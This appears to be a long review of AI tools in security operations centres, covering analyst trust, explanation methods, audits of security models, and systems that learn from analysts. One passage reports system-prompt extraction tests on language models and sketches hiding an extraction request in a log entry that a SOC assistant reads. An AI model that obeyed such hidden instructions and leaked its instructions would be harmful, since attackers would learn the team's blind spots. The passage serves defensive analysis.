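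The curve shows the researchers' interpretation of the interviews. They split the transcripts into short statements and labelled each by how much trust it expressed and how much explanation it concerned. They turned the labels into trust scores, averaged the scores at each level of detail, and drew the curve through the averages. In one example, an analyst said they would trust a system that summarised the threat quickly. The researchers labelled this as high trust at moderate detail and low trust at extreme detail, although the sentence they quote does not mention extreme detail.

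The researchers' published scores do not show the decline in trust. Their table gives trust scores out of ten for 20 statements by ten analysts. The average rises from 4.75 for the four statements about low detail to 6.5 for the ten about medium detail and 8.3 for the six about high detail. The decline may be in the data that the researchers left out for lack of space. Some of the published scores are also hard to interpret. One "low detail" statement came from an analyst who was complaining about lacking permission to see the deeper explanations. Another analyst praised the recommended actions for reducing panic, and the researchers scored this as nine for trust at high detail, but a list of actions can be very short.

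Too much detail may plausibly still put people off, since many interviewees said they would ignore it. But a designer can't use the curve to decide whether to show three features or ten. That would take an experiment in which analysts see the same alerts with different amounts of explanation.

The researchers briefly describe a trial in which analysts triaged ten alerts with a basic interface and with one that adapted its explanations to the user. Average triage time fell from 4.1 minutes with the basic interface to 3.3 with the adaptive one. The researchers don't report the number of participants. They counted trust as well placed when it matched the model's confidence, which happened 82% of the time with the adaptive interface and 64% with the basic one. An analyst who believed every confident mistake the model made would score very well on that measure.

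### Accepting a less accurate tool

Rastogi and colleagues claim that analysts were consistently willing to accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, but the interviews they quote give this little support. In the closest remark, one analyst said that extra information that was only 60% accurate could still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience which times those were. The analyst was talking about information added to an alert, not about whether the alert itself was right, and expected to learn when to ignore that information.

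On those terms the remark is reasonable. Suppose a correct note saves an analyst ten minutes and a wrong one wastes five. At 60% accuracy, notes save four minutes on average. But a wrong note might also lead her to dismiss a real attack. If a missed attack is as bad as losing the time for 500 investigations of 20 minutes each, as assumed earlier, the saving disappears once one wrong note in a thousand has that effect.

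Eriksson and Grov argue that a team might sometimes prefer a model with more false alerts if those alerts are easier to understand. For instance, reviewing 1,000 alerts at 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, while reviewing 1,500 at 12 minutes each takes 300. The model with more alerts is the better choice if it catches as many attacks and analysts judge alerts as well in 12 minutes as in 20.

An explanation can speed analysts up simply by sounding convincing. A security engineer interviewed by Mink and colleagues worried about an analyst who reads a wrong explanation, decides that the alert is a false positive, and is then hit by the attack. Another participant wanted tools to warn users that they can be wrong and to display any conflicting evidence. Interviews cannot establish how often analysts are misled by explanations, and the controlled experiments discussed later are better suited to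 measuring this.

### How much a tool may do on its own

The people who decide whether software may disconnect a server usually don't triage alerts. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations for *Navigating Autonomy*, including 16 chief information security officers, who run security for a whole organisation. The participants had worked in the field for an average of 15 years. In the interviews, held between November 2023 and January 2024, they went through their tasks one by one and considered how much of each they would hand over to AI.

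The practitioners were happy for AI to monitor systems, sift large volumes of data and draft documents, but mostly wanted people to handle crisis communication and decisions that depend on the company's circumstances. They were divided on automatic responses to attacks: they liked the speed, but many were unsure how much freedom to give the software. Their answers depended on how well the task suited a machine, how far they trusted the tool, how much damage a mistake could do, and whether anyone could undo it. If an attack would do serious damage and the response was reversible, they preferred to let the software act at once and correct it later.

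The formula from the previous section leads to a similar policy. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop loses two hours of work, while leaving a real intruder on it loses 200. Isolation is then worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds about 1%. If the corresponding figures for the payroll server are 1,000 and 2,000 hours, the threshold is 33%. A team could reasonably let the same detector isolate laptops but not servers, without changing its opinion of the detector.

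Seven of the 27 said they did not trust AI. Most of the others did, often with conditions. Sound regulation, a reputable supplier and having watched a tool produce good results under supervision all increased their trust. Seeing wrong predictions reduced it, as did the use of AI for propaganda or social scoring, although such uses have no bearing on whether a particular detector works. They wanted to know how a tool had reached a result and what data its developers had trained it on. Some also wanted a tool to always make the same decision when given the same inputs, which language-model assistants do not reliably do.

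Some of these experts expected to check a tool less as it proved reliable. That saves work, but the team will take longer to notice if the tool gets worse. Suppose a tool closes 200 alerts a day, 1% of them wrongly, and the team reviews ten of the closed alerts each day. The team will find a mistake about every ten days. If the error rate doubles after an update, they will find one about every five days, and it may take several weeks to tell that change from bad luck.

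*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (Boughton and Reid, 2025) surveyed 58 security professionals, recruited mainly through LinkedIn. Only 19% reported a high degree of trust in AI recommendations, and 34% partial trust. About 29% said their organisation let AI act alone only where the impact was low. One respondent trusted AI "for correlation, not for action".

Yet 84% said that AI had succeeded in filtering out or reducing irrelevant alerts, and one described going from 500 alerts a day to 50, most of which now mattered. If nobody looks at the 450 alerts filtered out each day, the team is relying on the software's judgement for all of them without much trust in it. Its analysts might still say, as one respondent did, that they don't act on an alert when they can't see why the tool raised it. Respondents seem to have thought they needed to trust the tool before responding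 to an alert, but not before letting it discard one. Nobody can know whether the discarded alerts were irrelevant unless someone reviews a sample of them.

### Adoption, training and junior staff

Figures for how many teams use AI vary so much that they are hard to combine. Two of the 20 people surveyed by Alahmadi and colleagues used machine-learning tools. Fourteen of the 18 interviewed by Mink and colleagues had used or designed such tools, but the researchers accepted only people with experience of software that classifies attacks. Roch and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of organisations used AI security tools or planned to. In the survey by Boughton and Reid, 68% of respondents said their organisation used at least one such tool.

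These numbers are not good evidence of a steep rise. People who answer a questionnaire about AI on LinkedIn probably work with it more than most. Respondents also received no definition of AI, so some may have had a chatbot in mind, although Boughton and Reid meant machine learning and excluded language models from their study. The denominators are also uncertain, since no whole number of people out of 58 rounds to 68%.

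Training seems to lag behind use. In the same survey, 57% of respondents had received no formal training in AI, and one said they had powerful tools but no idea how they worked. The researchers cite a similar finding from a 2022 survey by Darktrace, a company that sells AI security products. Analysts without training will find it difficult to use information about a model even if the vendor supplies it. For example, a list of training data helps only if the analyst knows that models tend to do worse on activity the data did not cover.

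The survey also touches on whether analysts might lose skills or never acquire them. About 62% of respondents said AI had significantly changed their routine, with less time spent on initial triage and more on investigation. Most of those who commented welcomed this, including one who was glad to spend less time as a "log-monkey". But most respondents had more than five years of experience in security, so they had probably already done plenty of routine triage. A beginner may learn what the nightly backup looks like by closing hundreds of harmless alerts. The practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said that knowledge of a network builds up through experience. If software closes the easy alerts, a new analyst starts with the hard ones and has less idea of what is normal.

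On the other hand, an analyst interviewed by Rastogi and colleagues thought a dashboard with good explanations could guide junior staff as a colleague would. This might matter a lot on a night shift with no senior analyst. Neither study tested what junior analysts knew, so both views remain guesses. A SOC could test them by occasionally having new analysts judge old alerts without the tool and comparing their results with those of analysts who joined before the tool was introduced.

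### What stated preferences cannot show

People can report some things about their own work very reliably. An analyst who had to call three departments to find out who owned a server knows that the alert didn't include the owner. When practitioners in several separate studies complain about missing context, tool designers should probably believe them.

Analysts' answers in interviews and surveys are weak evidence of what an explanation would do for them. Most of those who expected highlighted features to help had never seen them in a tool. Only observing analysts at work can show whether they would open an explanation on a busy shift. An analyst who feels more confident after reading one cannot tell from that feeling whether her decisions have improved, because she would need to know which of the alerts she closed were attacks.

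The wording of questions and the interview setting can also bias answers. Rastogi and colleagues asked which types of explanation "enhance your confidence" in responding to AI-generated alerts, which makes it easier to name a type, such as confidence scores or timelines, than to answer "none". Alahmadi and colleagues reached their interviewees through senior managers, and at one SOC they had to interview several coworkers together. An analyst may hesitate to admit in front of her coworkers that she closes alerts without reading them.

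Records of what analysts do would avoid these difficulties, but they can also mislead. In that study, practitioners at companies that monitor other firms' networks described pressure to report anything suspicious to the customer. One engineer said that most analysts there were afraid not to. A researcher who saw only their tickets would find many doubtful alarms escalated and might conclude that the analysts trusted the tool.

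## What audits of security models reveal about how they were built

A security model can do very well in its developers' tests by recognising something that has little to do with attacks. Researchers who examined published models found, for example, a malware detector that relied partly on which app store a program came from. An analyst who sees one alert at a time would have trouble noticing this, and so would a manager who sees only the reported accuracy. Finding it requires a way to inspect the model and someone who knows the data well enough to understand what the inspection shows.

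### Dividing one score among its features

SHAP, the feature-attribution method that came up in the interviews, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members.

Suppose a classifier gives an overnight transfer of forty gigabytes a score of 0.9. The score would be 0.1 with neither the hour nor the size, 0.3 with the hour alone and 0.2 with the size alone. The hour adds more when the size is already included, so the rule averages its contribution over both orders in which the two features can be added.

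| Order | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| B first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two averages add up to 0.8, the difference between a score of 0.1 and one of 0.9. With n features, the share of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

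where N is the set of all features and v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

An analyst can easily misread these shares. If the hour accounts for 0.45 of the score, she might expect the same transfer at noon to score 0.45. It would score 0.2, because the change removes the entire 0.5 that comes from the combination of hour and size, and the rule assigns only half of that to the hour.

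The shares also depend on which other events SHAP draws on. Most models can't run with an input missing, so to score an event without its hour, SHAP fills the gap with hours from other events. Two in the morning makes a big difference to the score if those events all took place in office hours, but almost none if they were all nightly backups.

Even a correctly computed attribution shows only which features moved the classifier's score, and those features may not indicate an attack. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on a recording in which they ran all their attacks at night. It would then score night-time activity highly, and the attribution would correctly give the hour a large share of the score, whether or not real intruders work at night.

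### Imitating a model with a small tree

An attribution covers one output, which is why Mink and colleagues class it as a local explanation, in contrast to a global one that covers the model's overall behaviour. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, argue that local explanations can mislead anyone trying to judge a whole model, because the impression depends on which outputs they happen to look at. Their program, Trustee, instead fits a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that imitates the model. It works roughly like this:

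1. Run the model on its training data and record its answers, right or wrong.
2. Take a random sample of these cases, and train a tree on part of it to predict the model's answers.
3. Try the tree on the rest of the sample. Wherever it disagrees with the model, add the case and the model's answer to the data, then draw a new sample and train another tree.
4. After about 50 rounds, keep the tree that imitates the model best, and cut it back to the ten or so branches that cover the most cases.
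5. Repeat the whole process about ten times, and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step is there because a single tree may owe its shape to the sample it came from.

Fidelity is the researchers' term for how closely the tree imitates the model. It differs from accuracy, since a tree can imitate a bad model perfectly. If fidelity is measured as the share of events on which the tree and the model agree, it is easy to inflate when alerts are rare. The example detector from earlier flags about 1,100 of a million events, so a tree that never raised an alert would agree with it 99.9% of the time. For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score, which is harder to inflate. Calculated for alerts, F1 combines the share of the tree's alerts that the model also raised with the share of the model's alerts that the tree reproduces, so a tree that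 raised none would score zero.

One tree in the study had 899 nodes, far too many for anyone to read, but cutting it back to the branches that cover the most cases can remove a rare attack entirely. The test data for that tree contained about 680,000 examples of one attack and three of another. The researchers evened out the number of examples of each attack before training, and a team that skipped this step might never see how the model handles the rare one.

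### A port scan with a missing packet

The intrusion detector nPrintML had scored almost perfectly on a public dataset. Jacobs and colleagues examined the tree for this model and found a shortcut that anyone who knows how attackers scan networks can understand.

In a port scan, an attacker tries to connect to many ports (numbered entry points) on a machine to find out which services it runs. nPrintML converts each of the first five packets in an exchange into 896 numbers and fills the places of any missing packets with −1. The branch of the tree that led to "port scan" tested whether one number from the second packet was −1, which in effect tested whether the exchange had a second packet.

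The researchers then went back to the dataset and found that most of its port scans consisted of a single packet, the attacker's request to open a connection, although the scans looked different in the original recordings. nPrintML could therefore find nearly all the scans in the data by checking for the lack of a second packet, without learning anything else about them.

To test nPrintML on another network, the researchers recorded about 12 hours of traffic on a university campus. Most scans there had a second packet, because the attackers cancelled each connection to avoid triggering a defence against floods of half-open connections. nPrintML identified 14% of 1,366 scans and none of 1,344 attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic. The labels came from Suricata, a rule-based detector, and the researchers counted traffic as harmless if Suricata raised no alert. Some of the disagreements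 may therefore be Suricata's mistakes, but it would have to be wrong very often to explain these results.

Only someone who knew that real scanners often send a second packet could tell from the tree that the rule was bad. Scans from another network would probably also have settled how to interpret the packet-header value that SHAP highlighted for Eriksson and Grov's participants.

Another model in the study shows that a tree can match a model on every recorded case and still miss most of what the model has learned. This model was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. A tree that tested just three bytes of each recording reproduced all of the network's decisions. The most important byte held a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a machine's hardware address in the rest, so it reflected how someone had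 prepared the files. But when Jacobs and colleagues altered those three bytes, the network did as well as before, with an average F1 of 0.955, because it could use other shortcuts. Its F1 fell to 0.398 only when they scrambled the first 128 of the 784 bytes.

### How common the problems are

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the previous decade, all from the four leading security conferences, for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data did not adequately represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers had trained or tuned the model with information they would not have had in practice, such as data from after the attacks it was supposed to detect.

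The app-store detector comes from this study. The auditors examined AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of its apps come from Google's store, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese stores. Anyone who collects harmless and malicious apps without regard to their origin will therefore get two groups that come largely from different stores.

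The auditors measured the effect by training a well-known detector, Drebin, on two datasets. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store. One added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, and the other added 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store. Drebin caught 96.4% of the malware in the first case and 84.6% in the second, so it missed more than four times as much when all the apps came from the same store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, a drop that most readers of a product sheet would ignore. One of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless was the web address play.google.com.

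Comparing a model with a simpler detection method can expose a shortcut without any explanation method. Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from small neural networks, computes 115 features for each packet. Arp and colleagues tested it on its developers' recording of an outbreak of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. With one false positive per 1,000 harmless packets, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious ones. A rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window, and flagged unusually high or low counts, caught 99.6%. The attack was so conspicuous in this recording that counting packets was enough. The auditors point out that this doesn't mean the simple rule would catch Mirai on a real network, or that Kitsune is bad at finding other attacks.

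A paper can contain one of these mistakes and still reach a correct conclusion, and the auditors do not claim otherwise. They asked 135 of the papers' authors about the findings, and the 49 who replied agreed with 63% of them on average. All 49 accepted that their paper might contain at least one of the mistakes.

Jacobs and colleagues found signs of trouble in all seven models they examined, but they could only examine models whose developers had released code and data, and they say their sample is in no way representative. Both studies also examined research prototypes. Commercial products might be better, because vendors have more varied data and customers who complain, or worse, because no outsider has checked them. The audits do show that reviewers at the best conferences missed such mistakes, so buyers are unlikely to spot them from a vendor's marketing material.

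### Audits of work with language models

The move to language models has brought back some of these mistakes in new forms. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security, from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, for nine mistakes. Again, every paper had at least one. The most common, in 53 papers, was failing to identify the model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work, and none of the 53 mentioned the problem.

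The name "GPT-4" can refer to several versions. To test whether the version matters, the auditors used three versions from OpenAI to repeat a published experiment in which a language model had to recognise hateful posts.

| Version | Share of hateful posts caught | Share of flagged posts that were hateful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | 41% | 96% |
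| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | 62% | 88% |

The newer versions apparently applied a stricter definition of hate, which the auditors think better instructions could probably correct. The danger is that a SOC might welcome such a change. If a supplier switched a triage assistant from the first version to the second, and the assistant's behaviour changed in the same way, false alerts would become rarer but missed attacks would more than triple. The team would notice the drop in false alerts within days but might not learn of the extra missed attacks for years.

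A team that runs its own copy of a model has a similar problem, because people often compress models to fit on smaller machines. Evertz and colleagues put a secret in the instructions of several models, told the models to keep it, and tried 16 kinds of attack to extract it. The attacks succeeded in 14% of attempts on one compressed version of CodeLlama, a small model, and in 63% on another version that was compressed to the same degree but came from a different source. The label "CodeLlama, eight-bit" fits both versions, so a team that recorded only that could not tell which one it had.

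Test data may also have been in the model's training data. The auditors found this problem clearly present, at least in part, in 20 papers and thought it likely in 27 more. Suppliers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't be sure. In a controlled test on finding flaws in program code, training a model on 20% of the test cases raised its F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11. A SOC that tests an assistant on a famous attack has the same problem, since the model may have been trained on several published accounts of how that attack ended. The team's own old alerts make a better test, provided they have never been shared outside the organization.

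In 23 papers, the prompts may have distorted the results, for example because every model got the same fixed prompt. In 24, the input was, or probably was, too long for the model, so part of it was cut off. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but an assistant that reads only the beginning of a long log can still miss an intruder who appears near the end.

The auditors sorted the papers into six topics, none of which was alert triage, so their percentages can't be applied to SOC assistants. The study by Tsegai and colleagues is more relevant, since its assistants all used the same model but still differed widely in how many attacks they missed. To judge an assistant, a team therefore needs its exact version number, but also needs to know how its developers instructed it and what it can search.

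### What a team can do with the information

Each of these modelling choices gives an expert something different to check.

| What the developers disclose | What an expert can check | What the team can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Who or what decided that an example was an attack, and whether failed attempts counted | Correct a sample of labels, or lower the priority of alerts for activity the team does not consider an attack |
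| Training period | Which attacks, and which changes to the company's systems, came later | Notice that the model has aged, and ask for retraining |
| Features | Whether each reflects an attack or only the way someone collected the data | Reject a feature, retrain and test again |
| Threshold | How many real and false alerts it produces at the company's own base rate | Move the threshold |
| Test split | Whether the test data came from a later period and a different network | Discount the reported accuracy, or repeat the test on the team's own alerts |
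| Instructions | When the assistant stops searching, and what it accepts as proof that an alert is harmless | Name a blind spot, and send those alerts to a person |
| Tools | Which records the assistant cannot reach | Connect the missing source, or have an analyst look it up |
| Model version | Whether the model has changed since the team last tested it | Rerun old alerts after a change, or reconstruct a past decision |

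Moving a threshold can help a great deal. In the earlier example, ten analysts could open 240 of the detector's alerts a day, and they found about 22 of the 99 real ones. Suppose the vendor discloses how the error rates vary with the threshold, and a stricter setting would catch 80% of attacks instead of 99% while cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. The detector would then raise 180 alerts, 80 of them real. The analysts could open them all and would find almost four times as many attacks as before, even though the detector would miss more.

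Those error rates are only useful if the vendor measured them properly. Arp and colleagues warn against choosing a threshold on the same data that produced the reported results, because that threshold will fit those data better than one chosen in advance would.

They also warn against splitting data at random when the data span a long period. Suppose one phishing campaign ran throughout March. A random split puts some of its emails in the training set and some in the test set, so the model is tested on a campaign it was trained on. It would not have had those examples on the first of March, when the team would have needed it most. A fairer test would train the model on data up to the end of February and test it on data from March.

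An expert can often tell without further testing that a model is out of date. If the training data end in December 2024 and the company moved its backups to a new provider in 2026, she can expect the model to flag the new backup traffic as unusual. She can also write a temporary rule for those alerts while the vendor retrains the model.

Rejecting a feature sometimes works. Arp and colleagues examined two systems that identify programmers by their coding style, trained on entries to a programming contest. Contestants often pasted the same personal template into every entry, including code they never used, and the systems relied heavily on it. When the auditors removed the unused code from the test entries, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training entries and retrained the systems, accuracy fell by only 6% for one and 7% for the other, because the systems then learned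 more from the code people had written for the task. With the VPN network, by contrast, removing the obvious shortcut would have left many others. A team that rejects a feature therefore also has to inspect the retrained model.

Reconstructing a decision matters most after something has gone wrong. Suppose an assistant closed an alert in March that turned out in June to be the start of an intrusion. To find out why, the team needs the instructions and model version used that day, and the results of each search. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, University of South Florida researchers had their assistant store all of these for every run. Running the assistant again may give a different answer, even with the same version, but the team could still tell from the stored results whether the assistant lacked the evidence or misjudged it.

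Many SOCs could not do everything in the table, because few people know both security and machine learning, and a customer usually can't retrain a vendor's model. But analysts can read a list of training dates or an assistant's instructions without knowing machine learning, and a team that can't change a model can still decide which of the model's alerts a person should always check.

### Who should see it

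Attackers could also use much of this information. Someone who has read the login rule can guess passwords more slowly to avoid triggering it, and someone who knows what an assistant accepts as harmless can try to supply it.

The South Florida team withheld its assistant's code and instructions. The instructions set out which sources to consult for each type of alert, what evidence is sufficient and when to give up a line of inquiry. The researchers thought publishing them would have shown outsiders the SOC's potential blind spots. They had also signed a non-disclosure agreement with the SOC, and thought a version without the sensitive details would no longer resemble the system they had tested.

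Their concern is reasonable, because most of the assistants in Tsegai and colleagues' study readily closed alerts after an empty search. An intruder who read in a published prompt that an empty search is grounds for closing an alert would have a good reason to delete logs. But the SOC's analysts have at least as good a reason to read that instruction, since they could change it so that an empty search sends the alert to a person.

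A long tradition in security favours openness. Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Arp and colleagues cite it in recommending that researchers test their detectors, where possible, against attackers who know how the detectors work. Anyone can do this without publishing anything. It guards against calling a detector robust when attackers simply don't know how it works yet. They may learn, because they can often buy a commercial product and practise against it.

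The principle fits a SOC less well than a cipher, though. The owner of a stolen key can replace it in minutes, but if someone learns that a company keeps no logs from half its servers, the company may need a year to fix that. Secrecy gives the company time, which a sensible team would use to close the gap. An attacker also can't buy one company's settings the way he can buy the product. The two can be kept separate, as with Elastic's login rule, which the vendor publishes while each customer can keep its own exceptions private.

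Treating disclosure to the team and publication as separate decisions resolves much of the dispute. In the South Florida SOC, analysts could read the assistant's instructions and write their own versions, while the public saw neither. Disclosure inside a team still carries some risk. Most of that SOC's analysts were students who stayed for a year or two, so a growing number of former staff know roughly how the SOC investigates alerts. They would have known much of that anyway from doing the work by hand.

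Deciding what to disclose is harder for a vendor with thousands of customers, because telling all of them is close to telling everyone. But some items in the table would help an attacker more than others. Knowing who labelled the training data or how the vendor split it for testing would help an attacker little, and customers need both to judge the reported accuracy. An exact threshold or a list of the most important features would be more useful to an attacker, so a vendor might reasonably show those only to customers who ask and agree to keep them confidential.

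A team also can't assume that an assistant will keep its instructions secret. In extraction tests by Evertz and colleagues, versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the secret in 5% to 16% of attempts, and versions of GPT-4o in at most 1%. Those models are now old, but even a low rate matters when an attacker can try thousands of times. In a SOC, the attacker would have to hide the request in something the assistant reads, such as a log entry, and then find a way to see the answer, which normally goes only to the analyst. A leak seems more likely to come from a former employee or a careless upload.

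With the instructions withheld, researchers outside the SOC can't check whether the South Florida assistant did well because of its general design or because its instructions suited one university's alerts. The team named the language models it ran and published its method for classifying how analysts used the assistant, with the resulting counts, but these details aren't enough to tell. An independent reviewer who signed the same non-disclosure agreement could compare the instructions with the alerts and report the findings without revealing either.

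## Systems that learn from analysts' judgments

Analysts at the South Florida SOC could edit an assistant's instructions. A team can also change a tool through the verdicts its analysts record, because every alert they close or escalate can become a training example. In principle, this puts local knowledge into a model that the team has no other way to alter. For instance, after analysts have closed enough alerts about the nightly backup, the model may stop raising them. But the model also learns any mistakes in the verdicts, and a test that scores the model against the same verdicts won't reveal them.

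### The daily loop in AI²

*AI²* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system of this kind, which MIT researchers developed with the security company PatternEx. Its methods are now old, but its feedback loop is simple. Every day, analysts tell AI² which unusual activity is malicious, and a classifier learns to imitate their judgments. This is meant to bridge the semantic gap that Sommer and Paxson described.

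1. The system summarises each user's last 24 hours in 24 numbers, such as the count of successful logins or the shortest time between logging in and paying. Security experts can choose these features, so some of their knowledge enters the model before anyone labels anything.
2. Three methods score how unusual each user is. Two of them compress the 24 numbers and try to reconstruct them, which works badly for unusual users. The third estimates how rare that combination of values is. The system converts the three scores to a common scale and averages them.
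3. A classifier trained on earlier verdicts ranks the same users by how likely they are to be attackers.
4. The analyst receives a fixed number of users to check, half from the top of each ranking.
5. She labels each one as normal or as a particular type of attack.
6. The system adds her labels to all the earlier ones and retrains the classifier, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It also refits the three outlier methods to the new data, ready for the next day.

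The half that comes from the outlier ranking is important because an analyst who saw only users the classifier already suspected would have little chance to teach it about a new kind of attack.

### What AI² caught

The researchers tested AI² on three months of logs from a large online platform, with 3.6 billion lines and 318 recorded attacks linked to individual users. The attack types they describe include logging in with stolen passwords, paying with stolen credit cards and abusing promotional codes, so the test seems closer to detecting online fraud than to detecting an intrusion into a company's file server.

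When the analyst could check 100 users a day, outlier detection alone found 42 of the attacks over 12 weeks. AI² found 143 when it started with no labels and 211 when it started with 28 days of old labels. The version that started with no labels did no better than outlier detection in the first week but was far ahead by the twelfth. The published detection rates imply that there were 38 attacks to find in that twelfth week.

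| Users checked per day | Found by outlier detection alone | Found by AI², starting without labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 13 |
| 100 | 2 | 24 |
| 200 | 3 | 33 |
| 500 | 11 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 36 |

Veeramachaneni and colleagues claim a more than tenfold improvement in detection, based on the results for 200 users a day in the final week. Over all 12 weeks, the rates for 200 users a day imply 190 attacks found, a little under three times the 71 found by outlier detection. Their claim of a fivefold cut in false positives compares showing analysts 200 users a day with showing them 1,000, the number outlier detection needed to find 28 of the 38 attacks in the final week.

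Most of what the analysts saw would still have been harmless. If each attack appeared on the list once, the 33 that AI² found in its last week accounted for about 2% of the 1,400 users shown.

The reported false-positive rate of 4.4% is puzzling. The system showed 200 users a day, nearly all of them harmless, so a rate of 4.4% would mean it ranked only about 4,500 users a day, yet the platform had hundreds of thousands. The researchers may have tested on a sample or calculated the rate in some other way. If they used a sample, finding the same attacks among all users with only 200 checks a day would be much harder.

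Also, only one side of the comparison had labels, so the result shows that labels help, but not that AI² chooses the best users to label. Choosing at random would probably be worse, though, because fewer than one user in 1,000 was malicious. An analyst who checked 100 random users a day would come across an attacker less than once every ten days on average.

The paper calls the 12 weeks both a deployment and a simulation. The analyst's answers presumably came from the platform's record of attacks, in which case no one had to work out whether a user was malicious. The researchers acknowledge that this record is incomplete, because some attacks went undetected and some investigations were inconclusive. Those attacks are labelled as legitimate activity in the data. If AI² ranked an undetected attacker first, the test would count that as a false positive, and the classifier would learn to treat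 such users as normal.

### One judgment for many alerts

Checking 200 users at 20 minutes each would take nine analysts a full shift. DeepCASE, which van Ede and colleagues presented in 2022, is meant to reduce this kind of work. It groups alerts that follow similar sequences of events, so an analyst can judge a whole group at once. In the login example, failed logins that follow a password expiry might form one group, and those that follow a port scan another.

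When an analyst labels a group of alerts all at once, the time saved and the damage from a wrong label both grow in proportion to the group's size. Suppose one of the 50 alerts in a group is an attack that began with the same events as the other 49. An analyst who inspects five alerts at random has a 10% chance of seeing the attack. If she misses it and labels the group harmless, the system will also apply that label to later sequences that resemble the group. With AI², the analyst labels users one at a time, so she would have to repeat a mistake for it to influence the system as much.

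Ndichu and colleagues give DeepCASE their highest evidence grade, which is for peer-reviewed systems that researchers tested with analysts in the field. That makes it better supported than most research on alert screening, though the grade describes the test setting rather than how well the system performed.

Microsoft's guided response system learns from past incidents. It can show an analyst similar earlier cases and recommend steps to contain the attack. Freitas and colleagues described it in 2024 as part of the company's Copilot for Security. This is the vendor's own account, so a buyer would want to repeat any test on their own incidents.

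Learning from past responses also differs from learning from past verdicts. An alert either came from an attack or it didn't, but the right response depends on which services the organisation can tolerate interrupting. If most earlier responders isolated the affected machine, a system that learns from them will tend to recommend isolation, even for a payroll server. The record also doesn't show what would have happened if the responders had done something else.

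### Learning what to look at

A system can also learn how analysts investigate and leave the verdict to them. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that suggests which information to examine for a given alert, such as packet counts or the contents of a message. The assistant learns by imitation. One model proposes what to examine, a second classifies choices as the first model's or an analyst's, and training aims to make the two hard to tell apart.

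The researchers had no records of real investigations to imitate, so they trained software agents to stand in for analysts. Each agent received an alert from one of two public datasets, asked for groups of features and then classified the alert. It earned points for a correct and confident answer. It also lost 0.02 points for every request but gained 0.2 for each new kind of information. This scoring encouraged the agents to keep looking, even though an analyst with sixty alerts waiting has a reason to stop early.

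Findings from simulated analysts may depend on how researchers build the simulations. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015), which used random forests as stand-ins for analysts, warns that a different kind of model would have different biases. The agents in ContextBuddy also had no local knowledge to pass on. The researchers removed internet addresses from the data to stop the models from favouring particular ones, which was sensible but also made it impossible to learn whose machine was involved.

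With ContextBuddy's suggestions, the agents' F1 scores rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other. Agents that accepted suggestions at random half the time also improved somewhat, so part of the gain may come from having more information. In about 15 cases, a suggestion led an agent to abandon a correct answer. Eleven of those changes caused false alarms and four caused missed attacks.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. Each person classified four alerts with all the features visible, four with only the features that ContextBuddy selected, and four while free to switch between the two views.

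| | All features | Selected features only | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 52 | 34 | 45 | 34 |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Correct on the one hard harmless alert, out of 13 people | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Participants performed best when information was hidden from them. They were also faster, although they rated their trust in the explanations slightly lower (4.95 against 5.23). Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one type of alert, harmless traffic that the underlying model tended to mistake for an attack, and each participant saw only one such alert per condition. The option to switch always came last, so tiredness may partly explain why its benefit vanished. When the two views disagreed, some participants followed the tool and others followed their own reading.

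A shorter list may well help beginners who face dozens of unfamiliar numbers. An experienced analyst already ignores most of those numbers, and a tool that shortens the list might hide the one she needs. Singh and colleagues plan to test professionals next, and they expect that the freedom to switch will suit experts better.

### What a label leaves out

In most of these systems, analysts give the model only a one-word label, such as "benign". A SOC at the security company FireEye also let analysts write comments explaining why they disagreed with its classifier, according to Sopan's 2018 talk, *Interpretation of Threat Prediction Model for SOC Analysts*. The classifier displayed its verdict and score, the features behind that verdict, and the features that mattered most across all alerts. Data scientists used the analysts' comments to improve the model.

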